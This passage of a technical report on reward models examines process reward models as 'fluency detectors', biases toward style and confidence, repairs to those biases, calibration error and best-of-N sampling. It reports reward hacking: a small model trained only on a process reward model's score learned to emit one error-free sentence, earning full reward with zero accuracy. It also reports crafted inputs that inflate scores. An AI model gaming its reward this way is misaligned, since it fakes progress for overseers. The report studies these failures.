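| Cut words from the steps | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rephrasing barely changed the scores, while the damaging edits had uneven effects. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average after an unfounded assumption was inserted, but many of the damaged solutions kept nearly their whole score. The Skywork model's score fell only slightly, which is harder to interpret. In the paper's example, the inserted assumption is that two numbers are both greater than 20, and no calculation changes. The Skywork model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so an assumption that does not affect the answer need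 not lower its score. The benchmark also pairs solutions with unrelated questions, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about which model's scores change more, so that result is best left aside.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. Their summary, rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines two runs, each with a different reward model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 and accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, and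 the Qwen reward model scores a solution by its worst step. They also found that inputs built to deceive a process reward model can raise its score for flawed solutions.

From these results they conclude that current process reward models work as "fluency detectors" and do not verify reasoning. Their rephrasing test makes this hard to accept as it stands, since a model that mainly scored style should give different scores when the style changes. GPT-4o may simply have turned fluent text into other fluent text, which would make the test weak evidence about how the models score clumsy writing. But changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution's wording untouched, and it lowered the score by 0.85 points with one model and 0.45 with the other, so both models must be sensitive to some of the content.

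The best evidence for the conclusion comes from rephrasing the solutions that the language model wrote after training with Skywork. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing the later solutions lowered the average to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for about 43% of the gain. The other 57% was also unearned, since accuracy in training had stayed near zero, but it came from something other than surface style, perhaps from wrong mathematics that looked plausible. The comparison with the earlier table is imperfect because the table covers the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training run used the smaller one.

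These reward models appear to check whether the steps agree with one another and with the question, and to give high scores when they find no error. This makes them risky as the only reward in training, because a language model can learn to write text that has no detectable errors but does not solve the problem. Best-of-N carries less of this risk because the generator has not learned from the scores and most of its samples are real attempts at a solution.

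Even the finding about surface style may not hold for every edit. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, inserted redundant steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones. This raised the score of a Qwen2.5-Math process reward model by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. Simple arithmetic explains how it can happen when the user averages the step scores. If a solution has k steps with average score r̄, and someone adds m steps with average score r′, the solution's score changes by

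m / (k + m) × (r′ − r̄).

Adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the mean score from 0.6 to 0.7. Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score for the Qwen model, and an extra step cannot raise the minimum unless it changes the scores of the other steps. The choice between mean and minimum may therefore explain part of the disagreement, as may the difference between making steps wordier and adding whole steps.

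The order of the steps can also affect how strongly scores correlate with correctness. When Shihab and colleagues rearranged steps that did not depend on one another, the correlation for Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

### Removing the question

If a reward model checks whether a solution answers the question, hiding the question from it should make its choices much worse. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with best-of-N on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy for three combinations of generator and reward model.

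| Reward model and number of samples | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B, 16 samples | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7B, 16 samples | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B, 8 samples | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

All three models kept most of their benefit when the question was removed. The Skywork models lost at most 0.4 points, though for the smaller one this was about a fifth of its 2.1-point gain. The Llama model lost 3.0 of its 10.4 points.

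Xu and colleagues infer that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. However, a written solution usually repeats much of the question. One that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" contains most of what a reader needs to check the next step. Reward models also evidently use the question when they have it, because supplying the wrong question hurt selection more than supplying none. With the Llama model, the wrong question made the choice slightly worse than no selection at all.

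The experiment points to a weakness that matters for best-of-N. If the generator overlooks a condition in the question and solves the easier problem without mistakes, its solution will be internally consistent. A user can test for this by deleting a condition from a question, solving the altered problem, and scoring that solution and a correct one against the original question.

### How training data produce these biases

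Leng and colleagues point out that the chosen and rejected answers in typical preference datasets differ clearly in length, tone and correctness. When all three differences predict the same choice, a reward model can reduce its training loss by relying on any of them, and tone is often easier to detect than a factual error. Labellers who reward confident wording add to the bias towards it. Few answers in preference datasets state a confidence level, so the datasets also provide little evidence about when high confidence is justified.

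Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such patterns in a public dataset used to train four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, labellers picked it 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then made paired edits for these two features and for length, flattery and vagueness, and had three people judge each pair. Across all five features, the presence of the edited feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a clearer positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

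Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. They may, but even a small learned bonus would have a large effect on this test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.18, since σ(0.18) is about 0.54. If two answers are otherwise equal, that bonus puts the one with jargon first every time, and the same happens in best-of-N. A small bias can therefore decide many close comparisons but will rarely outweigh a large difference in quality.

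This evidence shows which answers people preferred, mostly on open-ended questions, not whether the answers were correct. It supports the general explanation that reward models learn to score style from their training data, but it does not show how much each dataset contributes to errors on factual questions.

### Repairing a reward model

The cheapest repair removes a direction from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. In the earlier formula, the score is ⟨u, h⟩, which combines the learned weights u with the hidden representation h. Fein and colleagues average h over hedged answers, subtract its average over matching direct answers, and scale the result to length one. This gives a vector p that points from direct wording towards hedged wording. They then replace h with

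h′ = h − ⟨p, h⟩p.

The new score is ⟨u, h⟩ − ⟨u, p⟩⟨p, h⟩. If a hedge moves the representation by 5 units along p and ⟨u, p⟩ is −0.4, that movement lowers the original score by 2 points but has no effect on the new one. Replacing u with u − ⟨u, p⟩p gives the same new scores, so for a model with a single linear output layer, the user can edit the weights once and then score answers with no extra computation.

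In the hedging test, this repair cut the average accuracy drop from 22.6 points to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The length repair brought most of the newer models' accuracy on wordy solutions close to their accuracy on concise ones, as the earlier table shows. It had a much smaller effect on actual selection, raising average best-of-N accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% with 64 samples per GSM8K question. Length had little influence on the choice even before the repair, since the average correlation between reward and length within a question was only 0.076 in absolute size.

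The method also failed when applied to agreement with the user. With the model from Malik and colleagues, the method raised agreement with wrong guesses on the mathematics questions from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model had previously ranked wrongly, the method cut agreement with users' correct guesses from 96.3% to 27.6%. Agreement sometimes indicates a correct answer, so removing it removes useful information along with the bias.

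Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, make a similar edit to the output weights but choose the direction and strength differently. Their method learns a direction for each of several attributes, such as length and confidence. For each attribute, it chooses the strength that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit. On a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most influence the scores, without knowing which answers are better.

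On RM-Bench-Hard, a benchmark for biases towards superficial features, five reward models had a mean ranking accuracy of 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Repairing the models raised this to 60.8%, while the better of two methods that retrain the reward model reached 56.8%. The repaired models still ranked about two pairs in five wrongly.

Developers can also retrain the reward model on counterfactual data, which are answers edited to break the link between a feature and the label. Leng and colleagues made versions of each answer with high and low stated confidence, then trained the reward model to score the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one for chosen answers and below it for rejected answers. After this training, the high-confidence version of a rejected answer outscored the low-confidence one 38% of the time, down from 94%. Accuracy on pairs without confidence numbers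 fell only from 83% to 82%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had an unwanted feature such as jargon, added that feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. The model's average disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

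This design makes such overcorrection likely because the feature appears only in rejected answers, so the model can learn to penalise it everywhere. Balanced pairs should work better for a user who cares about correctness. Half would pair a plain right answer with a polished wrong one, and the other half would pair a polished right answer with a plain wrong one, so that only correctness, and not polish, would predict which answer is preferred.

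Adversarial training takes this further by having developers search for wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, add them to the training data labeled as wrong, retrain the model and search again. Tiwari and colleagues recommend the method for process reward models but do not test it. It addresses only the mistakes that the search finds, and each round requires new labels and more training.

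### Fixing one bias can strengthen another

Length, hedging and flattery tend to occur together, so correcting one can change the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths and repeated each run four times.

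With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the language model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both shifts.

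Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation shifting from length to confidence. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models tend to score answers higher without them, so cutting hedges both reduces the length penalty and raises the reward. This fits the rise in confidence but does not fully explain a 15-point loss of accuracy. A strong penalty could also reduce accuracy directly, by removing facts or reasoning that helped the language model reach the right answer. The experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of ordinary training, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

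The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that strengthens another bias or lowers true quality. This holds even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four language models for which the reward model and all the test results are identical, but training with the repaired reward leads to different outcomes. The outcomes depend on which answers each language model tends to write, which a fixed test set does not show. The researchers found that none of 30 published repairs had enough evidence to rule out these failures.

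They retested an earlier correction for length. Over all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias, whichever direction that had been. In a best-of-N test on GSM8K, one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same question, so a correction that works on average over different questions can still make the choice worse.

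Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair on the answers it leads to, with at least two language models, and recording changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For best-of-N, this means running the 32-sample test before and after the repair with the generator that will be used in practice. If accuracy does not rise, the repair has not helped, even if the paired edits show the original bias is gone.

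## Checking whether scores can be read as probabilities, and correcting them

A reward model that does well in the 32-sample test can usually pick a good answer from a set. The user may also want to know how likely that answer is to be correct, for instance to decide whether to show it. Many reward models return a number between 0 and 1, and applying σ to a raw score also gives such a number. These numbers look like probabilities but often differ widely from the observed rate of correct answers.

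### Why a Bradley–Terry score is not the chance of being correct

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. If two answers score 2 and 1, applying σ gives 0.88 and 0.73. If we subtract 4 from both scores, it gives 0.12 and 0.05. Both versions of the model predict that a labeller will pick the first answer 73% of the time, and they fit the training data equally well. The data give no reason to prefer 88% over 12% as the chance that the first answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an additional calibration layer for anyone who needs a confidence level from such a model.

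Comparing answers to different prompts would remove some of this freedom, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. When the prompts differ, c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel, so the data would fix the scores on different prompts relative to one another. One constant for the whole model would remain free, and the scores would still measure preference.

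The resulting error can be large. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied σ to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The answers came from PPE, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. Reading the results as probabilities would lead one to expect 90% of the answers to be correct, but 47% were.

### Three meanings of "miscalibrated"

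This report has so far used "miscalibration" to mean a mismatch between the scores and the observed rate of correctness, which is the most useful meaning for someone choosing answers.

Other researchers use "calibration" to refer to the probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model gives for pairs of answers. When two scores differ by 1, labellers should pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the pairwise probabilities are miscalibrated. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula follows from assuming that the difference in quality between two answers has a logistic distribution centred on the difference in their scores. Real judgements may be more or less noisy than this distribution implies. Even perfectly calibrated pairwise probabilities would not show whether an answer is correct,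 because labellers can prefer one wrong answer to another 73% of the time.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the word for an answer's rank among the language model's own answers to the same prompt. They define the calibrated reward as

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)),

where z is a random answer from the language model. An answer with a calibrated reward of 0.9 outscores about 90% of the model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness, scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and plotted the scores against the ranks. On most prompts the points lay well away from the line where score and rank agree, and the size of the deviation varied between prompts. The same score can therefore be outstanding on one prompt and ordinary on another.

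The test had no correctness labels, so this finding does not show that the scores disagree with correctness. If all 100 answers to a question are wrong, the highest-scoring one still has a calibrated reward near 1. This rank-based reward is useful in training because it puts all prompts on a common scale. Balashankar and colleagues estimated it from 100 answers per prompt, transformed it, and trained a model on the result. A larger language model then compared the best of four answers from the trained model with the best of four from the original model. The trained model won more often than models trained with earlier methods did, by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries.

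### Measuring the error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares scores with correctness in groups. The user sorts answers into bins by score and finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers, where all answers in a bin have the same score.

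| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.18. The reward model is overconfident in all three bins.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score p and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

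Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − c)²

In the example, the Brier score is 0.229. Replacing each score with the fraction of answers in its bin that are correct brings ECE to zero but lowers the Brier score only to 0.195. The remaining error comes from right and wrong answers that have the same score, which rescaling cannot separate.

A useless model can have a good ECE. A model that gave every answer 0.49, the overall share correct in the example, would have an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the overconfident model's 0.229, so it is best to report both measures. ECE also depends on how many bins researchers use, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

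### Where calibration matters

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores for one question, so a correction that keeps this order cannot improve the choice, however much it lowers ECE. Other corrections can change the choice. Some give a whole range of scores the same value, which creates ties, and others retrain part of the reward model, which may change the order. Rescaling step scores can also change the choice if the user then averages them. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.55. The second has the higher mean, but if the correction squares every step score, the first does. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score avoids this problem.

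Calibration matters when a decision depends on the size of the score. Suppose a correct answer earns the user 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. Returning an answer is worthwhile only if its chance p of being correct satisfies p − 4(1 − p) > 0, so p must exceed 0.8. In the table above, the answers that score 0.9 would pass, but only 70% of them are right, so each would lose the user half a point on average. If the scores were calibrated, none of these answers would pass.

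The same problem arises when someone compares scores across questions, for example to send the 50 least reliable answers to a human. If history answers score higher than equally reliable physics answers, the human will see too many physics answers. Calibration also affects how many samples to draw for each question, and it can affect training, where the size of the reward determines how much the language model changes.

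### Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed

Users often read a process reward model's score as the chance that the generator will go on to reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this reading with six generators and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Each generator wrote eight solutions to every question. From the end of each step in a solution, the researchers had the same generator continue eight times. They estimated the success rate at that step as the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer, so six out of eight gave 0.75. These estimates are rough, with a standard error of about 0.18 when the true rate is 0.5.

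The table gives the ECE before and after the correction described below, for MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the harder AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The two R1 generators are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Generator | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
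| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the errors were overestimates. One reason is that the reward model is given the question and the steps so far, but not which generator will continue. A strong generator might finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time, but the partial solution gets the same score in both cases.

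Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write this as a sum. Let q₁ be the success rate of the generator that produced the training labels, and q₂ that of the generator now in use. The error in a score r is then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

If r is 0.75, q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.4, the reward model's score is 0.05 too low for the generator it learned from and 0.35 too high for the new one. The researchers trained a process reward model for problems with images and checked both cases. Measured against the original labels, its errors on similar problems centred on zero. When a weaker generator continued the solutions, the scores were too high on average, by a larger margin on an unfamiliar set of problems.

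A mismatch between generators fits the MATH500 results, where the errors were largest for the two Llama models, but it fits the AIME results less well. On AIME, the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which had the highest single-sample accuracy of the six models, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved almost nothing. Llama-3.2-1B's mistakes may have been easier for the reward model to recognise.

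### Correcting the scores

The simplest corrections apply one rule to every score. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. All three need a set of answers with known results, and they work when the errors are similar across questions. Park and colleagues found that they often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B. But they generally did poorly on AIME, because a rule fitted to easier questions did not fit harder ones.

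The researchers' own method, quantile regression, retrains a small part of the reward model so that the correction can depend on the question and the steps. In place of one score, the model predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p).

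With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss, while one that is 0.2 too low adds only 0.02. Training therefore lowers this prediction until the true rate falls below it only about one time in ten. The median prediction serves as the corrected score, and the 10% prediction serves as a cautious lower estimate.

The correction lowered ECE for every generator on both sets of problems. The lowest ECE, for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, was easy to achieve because that generator solved only 0.4% of the problems in single attempts. A model that always predicted failure would also have had a very low ECE. When Park and colleagues gave every bin equal weight, a substantial error remained on AIME, including 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Equal weighting gives more influence to the few partial solutions with high scores, which are often the ones a user would act on.

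Separate quantile predictions can contradict one another, for example if the predicted 60th percentile is lower than the 50th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with optimal transport, a method for mapping one probability distribution onto another. The model learns a single curve that cannot decrease, from which the user can read any quantile. With the same process reward model, this lowered ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for the paper's version of quantile regression.

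That comparison does not settle which method is better, because Ma and colleagues used a simpler form of quantile regression than the original, and their MATH500 figures include questions from the training data. They also report larger errors before correction than Park and colleagues do, for example 0.77 rather than 0.51 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME with the same reward model. After correction, the errors on AIME still ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

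Qiao and colleagues use several scoring heads on one model. A small network estimates which heads are most reliable for each solution, and a second adjustment multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's score and β sets the strength. If two equally weighted heads give 0.9 and 0.5 and β is 0.4, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.61. If both give 0.9, it stays at 0.9. The adjustment lowers scores only where the heads disagree. Because the heads all learn from the same labels, they may all overestimate a weaker generator in the same way, and this method would not correct that error.

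On four sets of problems with images, the method cut average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. Its best-of-16 accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary process reward model and 54.3% for majority vote. To improve accuracy, the method must have changed how answers were ranked, since better calibration alone would not have changed which answer came first.

### Using the corrected score to decide how many samples to draw

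Suppose the generator's success rate on a question is p. For the chance of at least one correct answer, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, to be at least C, the user needs

N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number.

For C = 0.99, the rule gives 2 samples when p is 0.9, 13 when p is 0.3 and 44 when p is 0.1. Overestimating p therefore leads the user to draw too few samples. If the score is 0.9 but the true rate is 0.3, the user draws 2 samples instead of 13, and they include a correct answer only 51% of the time.

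The rule guarantees coverage, which gives the same accuracy only if the reward model picks a correct answer whenever there is one. The estimate of p is also uncertain, which is why Park and colleagues used the 10% prediction. They prove that, with no limit on the number of samples, the chance of success is at least C(1 − β′), where β′ is the share of cases in which the true rate falls below the prediction. With C = 0.99 and β′ = 0.1, this lower bound is about 89%. The proof assumes a perfect choice among the samples and new questions that resemble the calibration questions.

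In their experiment, the reward model scored the question before the generator wrote any steps, and the rule set the number of samples, up to 64. The uncorrected scores ranked the answers in every case, so only the number of samples changed. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for four of the six generators.

| Generator | One sample | 64 samples | Number set by uncorrected score | Number set by corrected score | Average samples with corrected score |
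|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

With uncorrected scores, the rule drew about one sample per question on average, which removed almost all the benefit of best-of-N. The rule draws a single sample only when p is at least 0.99, so the reward model must have scored nearly every question that high. This may be because it had learned to lower its score when it found an error, and a solution with no steps contains no errors. With corrected scores, the rule drew 15 to 41 samples on average and kept most of the benefit.

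On AIME, using the corrected scores to set the number of samples saved very little, because the average was still 58 to 64. Llama-3.2-1B used all 64 samples on every question and still solved fewer than 2% of the questions. Drawing the most samples for the hardest questions is wasteful when the generator has almost no chance of solving them, and it would be better to return no answer or switch to a stronger model. Park and colleagues mention both options but do not test them.

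Correcting the scores also cannot make up for poor ranking. When the researchers used another process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, to choose among 64 answers from R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell to 62.8%, compared with 75.6% for a single sample, even though ReasonEval's scores were already fairly well calibrated. Using corrected scores to set the number of samples raised accuracy to 70.2%, mainly by giving the reward model fewer chances to pick a wrong answer, but this was still below the accuracy of a single sample.

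### Asking directly whether an answer is correct

Agnihotri and Kapoor start from a language model with 27 billion parameters and a trained output layer that assigns probabilities to a list of options. They ask the model whether the final answer is correct, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the options, and it responds without writing out any reasoning. They ask again with the options reversed and average the results, because language models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

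They then correct the average probability p with Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts its log-odds:

corrected p = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Their fitted values for mathematics were a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.36 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.85. In tests on fixed sets of answers, about 100 labels were enough to fit a and b, and more labels improved the results very little. They used 1,024 labels for the training experiment below.

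A hundred labels are enough to fit two parameters but too few to check the result reliably. With ten bins, each holds about ten answers, so the share correct in a bin has a standard error of up to 0.16. Taking the labels from 100 different questions also helps, since 100 answers to three questions would mostly reflect how hard those three questions are.

The researchers used the corrected probability as the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. The ECE was 0.074 over the 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during training. In a separate run, they used the same 27-billion-parameter model without the special output layer and corrected its ordinary next-token probabilities for the two options in the same way. The ECE in that run was 0.141. They had fitted both corrections to answers from four other generators, so the version with the special layer stayed reasonably calibrated on a new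 generator.

Halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the trained model's accuracy. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 72.2% before training to 76.8% with the better-calibrated reward and 75.5% with the other. The 1.3-point difference is within the margin of error, and each version had only one training run. Training on the known answers gave 76.9%. The training method compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same problem, so an error that raises all eight rewards equally has no effect. More than half of these groups of eight contained only right or only wrong answers, and the model could not learn much from those with either reward.

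The 0.141 figure is not for a conventional reward model. To compare against one, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the Skywork model and gave both models 100 labels from each benchmark. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Decision model, 27B | Skywork reward model, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE (is this answer correct?) | 0.184 | 0.217 |
| JudgeBench | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| RM-Bench | 0.160 | 0.079 |
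| RewardBench 2 | 0.214 | 0.153 |

Correcting the Skywork model's scores with two parameters fitted to the 100 labels cut its ECE on PPE from 0.455 to 0.073, close to the decision model's 0.058. The remaining difference between the models is in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. About 47% of the PPE answers are correct, so giving every answer a probability of 0.47 would produce a Brier score of 0.249. The corrected Skywork model did only somewhat better. It clearly beat a constant guess on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which resemble the preference pairs in its training data. The two models differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot establish which kind of output is better in general.

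Calibration got worse on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on 1,758 problems that Qwen3-1.7B mostly failed, the decision model gave the answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The correction came from a set in which 36% of the mathematics answers were correct, which probably explains much of the error. If the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 17% but right and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores, the log-odds of every score should fall by about 1.0, so a score of 0.5 should become 0.27.

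Moving to a different subject can have a similar effect. When the correction fitted to mathematics was applied to programming questions, the ECE was 0.142, and only 74% of the programming answers that scored above 0.9 before correction were right. Refitting with 100 programming labels lowered the ECE to 0.090. Agnihotri and Kapoor also recommend refitting for hard mathematics problems but have not tested it on them.

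### Letting labellers reject every answer

Many questions have no answer key, so developers cannot fit scores to correctness. They can still give the scores a meaningful zero by changing what they ask labellers. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an "outside option" to each comparison, which lets the labeller reject all the answers. The rejection option has a fixed score of 0, and the probability that the labeller picks answer i is

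P(i) = exp(rᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)).

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejecting both answers. Suppose two answers score 1 and −1. The formula predicts that the labeller picks the first 67% of the time, picks the second 9% of the time and rejects both 24% of the time. Subtracting 3 from both scores raises the predicted rejection rate to 87%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first answer's predicted chance of beating the second would stay at 88% after the same shift. With the rejection option, the shift changes the loss, so the data determine the level of the scores as well as their differences.

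A score above 0 means that a labeller choosing whether to accept or reject the answer would accept it more than half the time. Acceptability can differ from correctness for the same reasons that preference can. Labellers' standards may also vary between prompts, since they will probably tolerate less error in an answer about medicine than in a poem.

A threshold that works for one random answer may be too low for the best of 32, because each extra unacceptable answer is another chance for an undeserved high score. Rho and Lee tested this on film reviews written by a very small language model, using a program that detects positive sentiment in place of human labellers. The number of times the top-scoring answer was unacceptable but still scored above 0 rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32.

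To counter this, they raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. They collect scores on prompts where the generator rarely writes an acceptable answer, and let F(t) be the share of those scores at or below t. The threshold t for N samples then satisfies

F(t)ᴺ = F(0).

If 90% of single answers to these prompts score below 0, the threshold for 16 samples is the score that 99.3% of single answers fall below, because the chance that all 16 fall below it is 0.993¹⁶, or about 90%. The best of 16 is then no more likely to pass than one random answer was at the original threshold of 0. The method draws samples in batches and stops as soon as an answer passes.

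With two batches of 16, the number of unacceptable answers that passed fell from 210 to 63, but the share of acceptable answers that passed also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%. Compared with ordinary best-of-32, the stricter threshold stopped 147 more bad answers and withheld 474 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if showing a bad answer is more than about three times as harmful as withholding a good one. The experiment is too small and artificial for these numbers to apply elsewhere, but a user can make the same calculation with the answers that best-of-N selects in the 32-sample test. Those selected answers are also the best data for fitting any correction to the final score, because a score calibrated on random samples can still be too high for the answer that best-of-N selects.

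## Choosing how many answers to sample and how to combine scores with votes

Each extra answer may be the first correct one, or a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly, like solution F in the six-sample example. A user therefore has to decide how many answers to sample, and whether to pick the highest-scoring answer or combine the scores with votes.

### How more samples can lower accuracy

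*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives the accuracy of best-of-N for every N. The formula replaces each answer's score with a rank u, the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score lower. Q(u) is the chance that an answer at rank u is correct.

If the user draws N answers, one at rank u wins when the other N − 1 all rank below it. Each of them does so with probability u, so they all do with probability uᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N answers could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging Q(u) over this density gives the accuracy of best-of-N:

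V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

For N = 1 the density is flat, and V(1) is single-sample accuracy. As N grows, the density concentrates near u = 1, so the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring answers. The selected answer comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 4% for N = 4, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256. If every answer in the top 1% is wrong, best-of-256 fails at least 92% of the time, however well the reward model ranks the other answers.

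The table shows this calculation for an invented reward model. Up to rank 0.99, the chance that an answer is correct equals its rank, so Q(u) = u. Above 0.99, every answer is wrong. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if Q(u) = u held at every rank.

| N | Winner from the top 1% | Accuracy, top 1% wrong | Accuracy without the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4% | 76.1% | 80.0% |
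| 10 | 10% | 81.4% | 90.9% |
| 64 | 47% | 51.2% | 98.5% |
| 256 | 92% | 7.5% | 99.6% |

The defect has little effect on best-of-4 but ruins best-of-256. A test on pairs would hardly reveal it, because it lowers ranking accuracy only from 83% to 81%.

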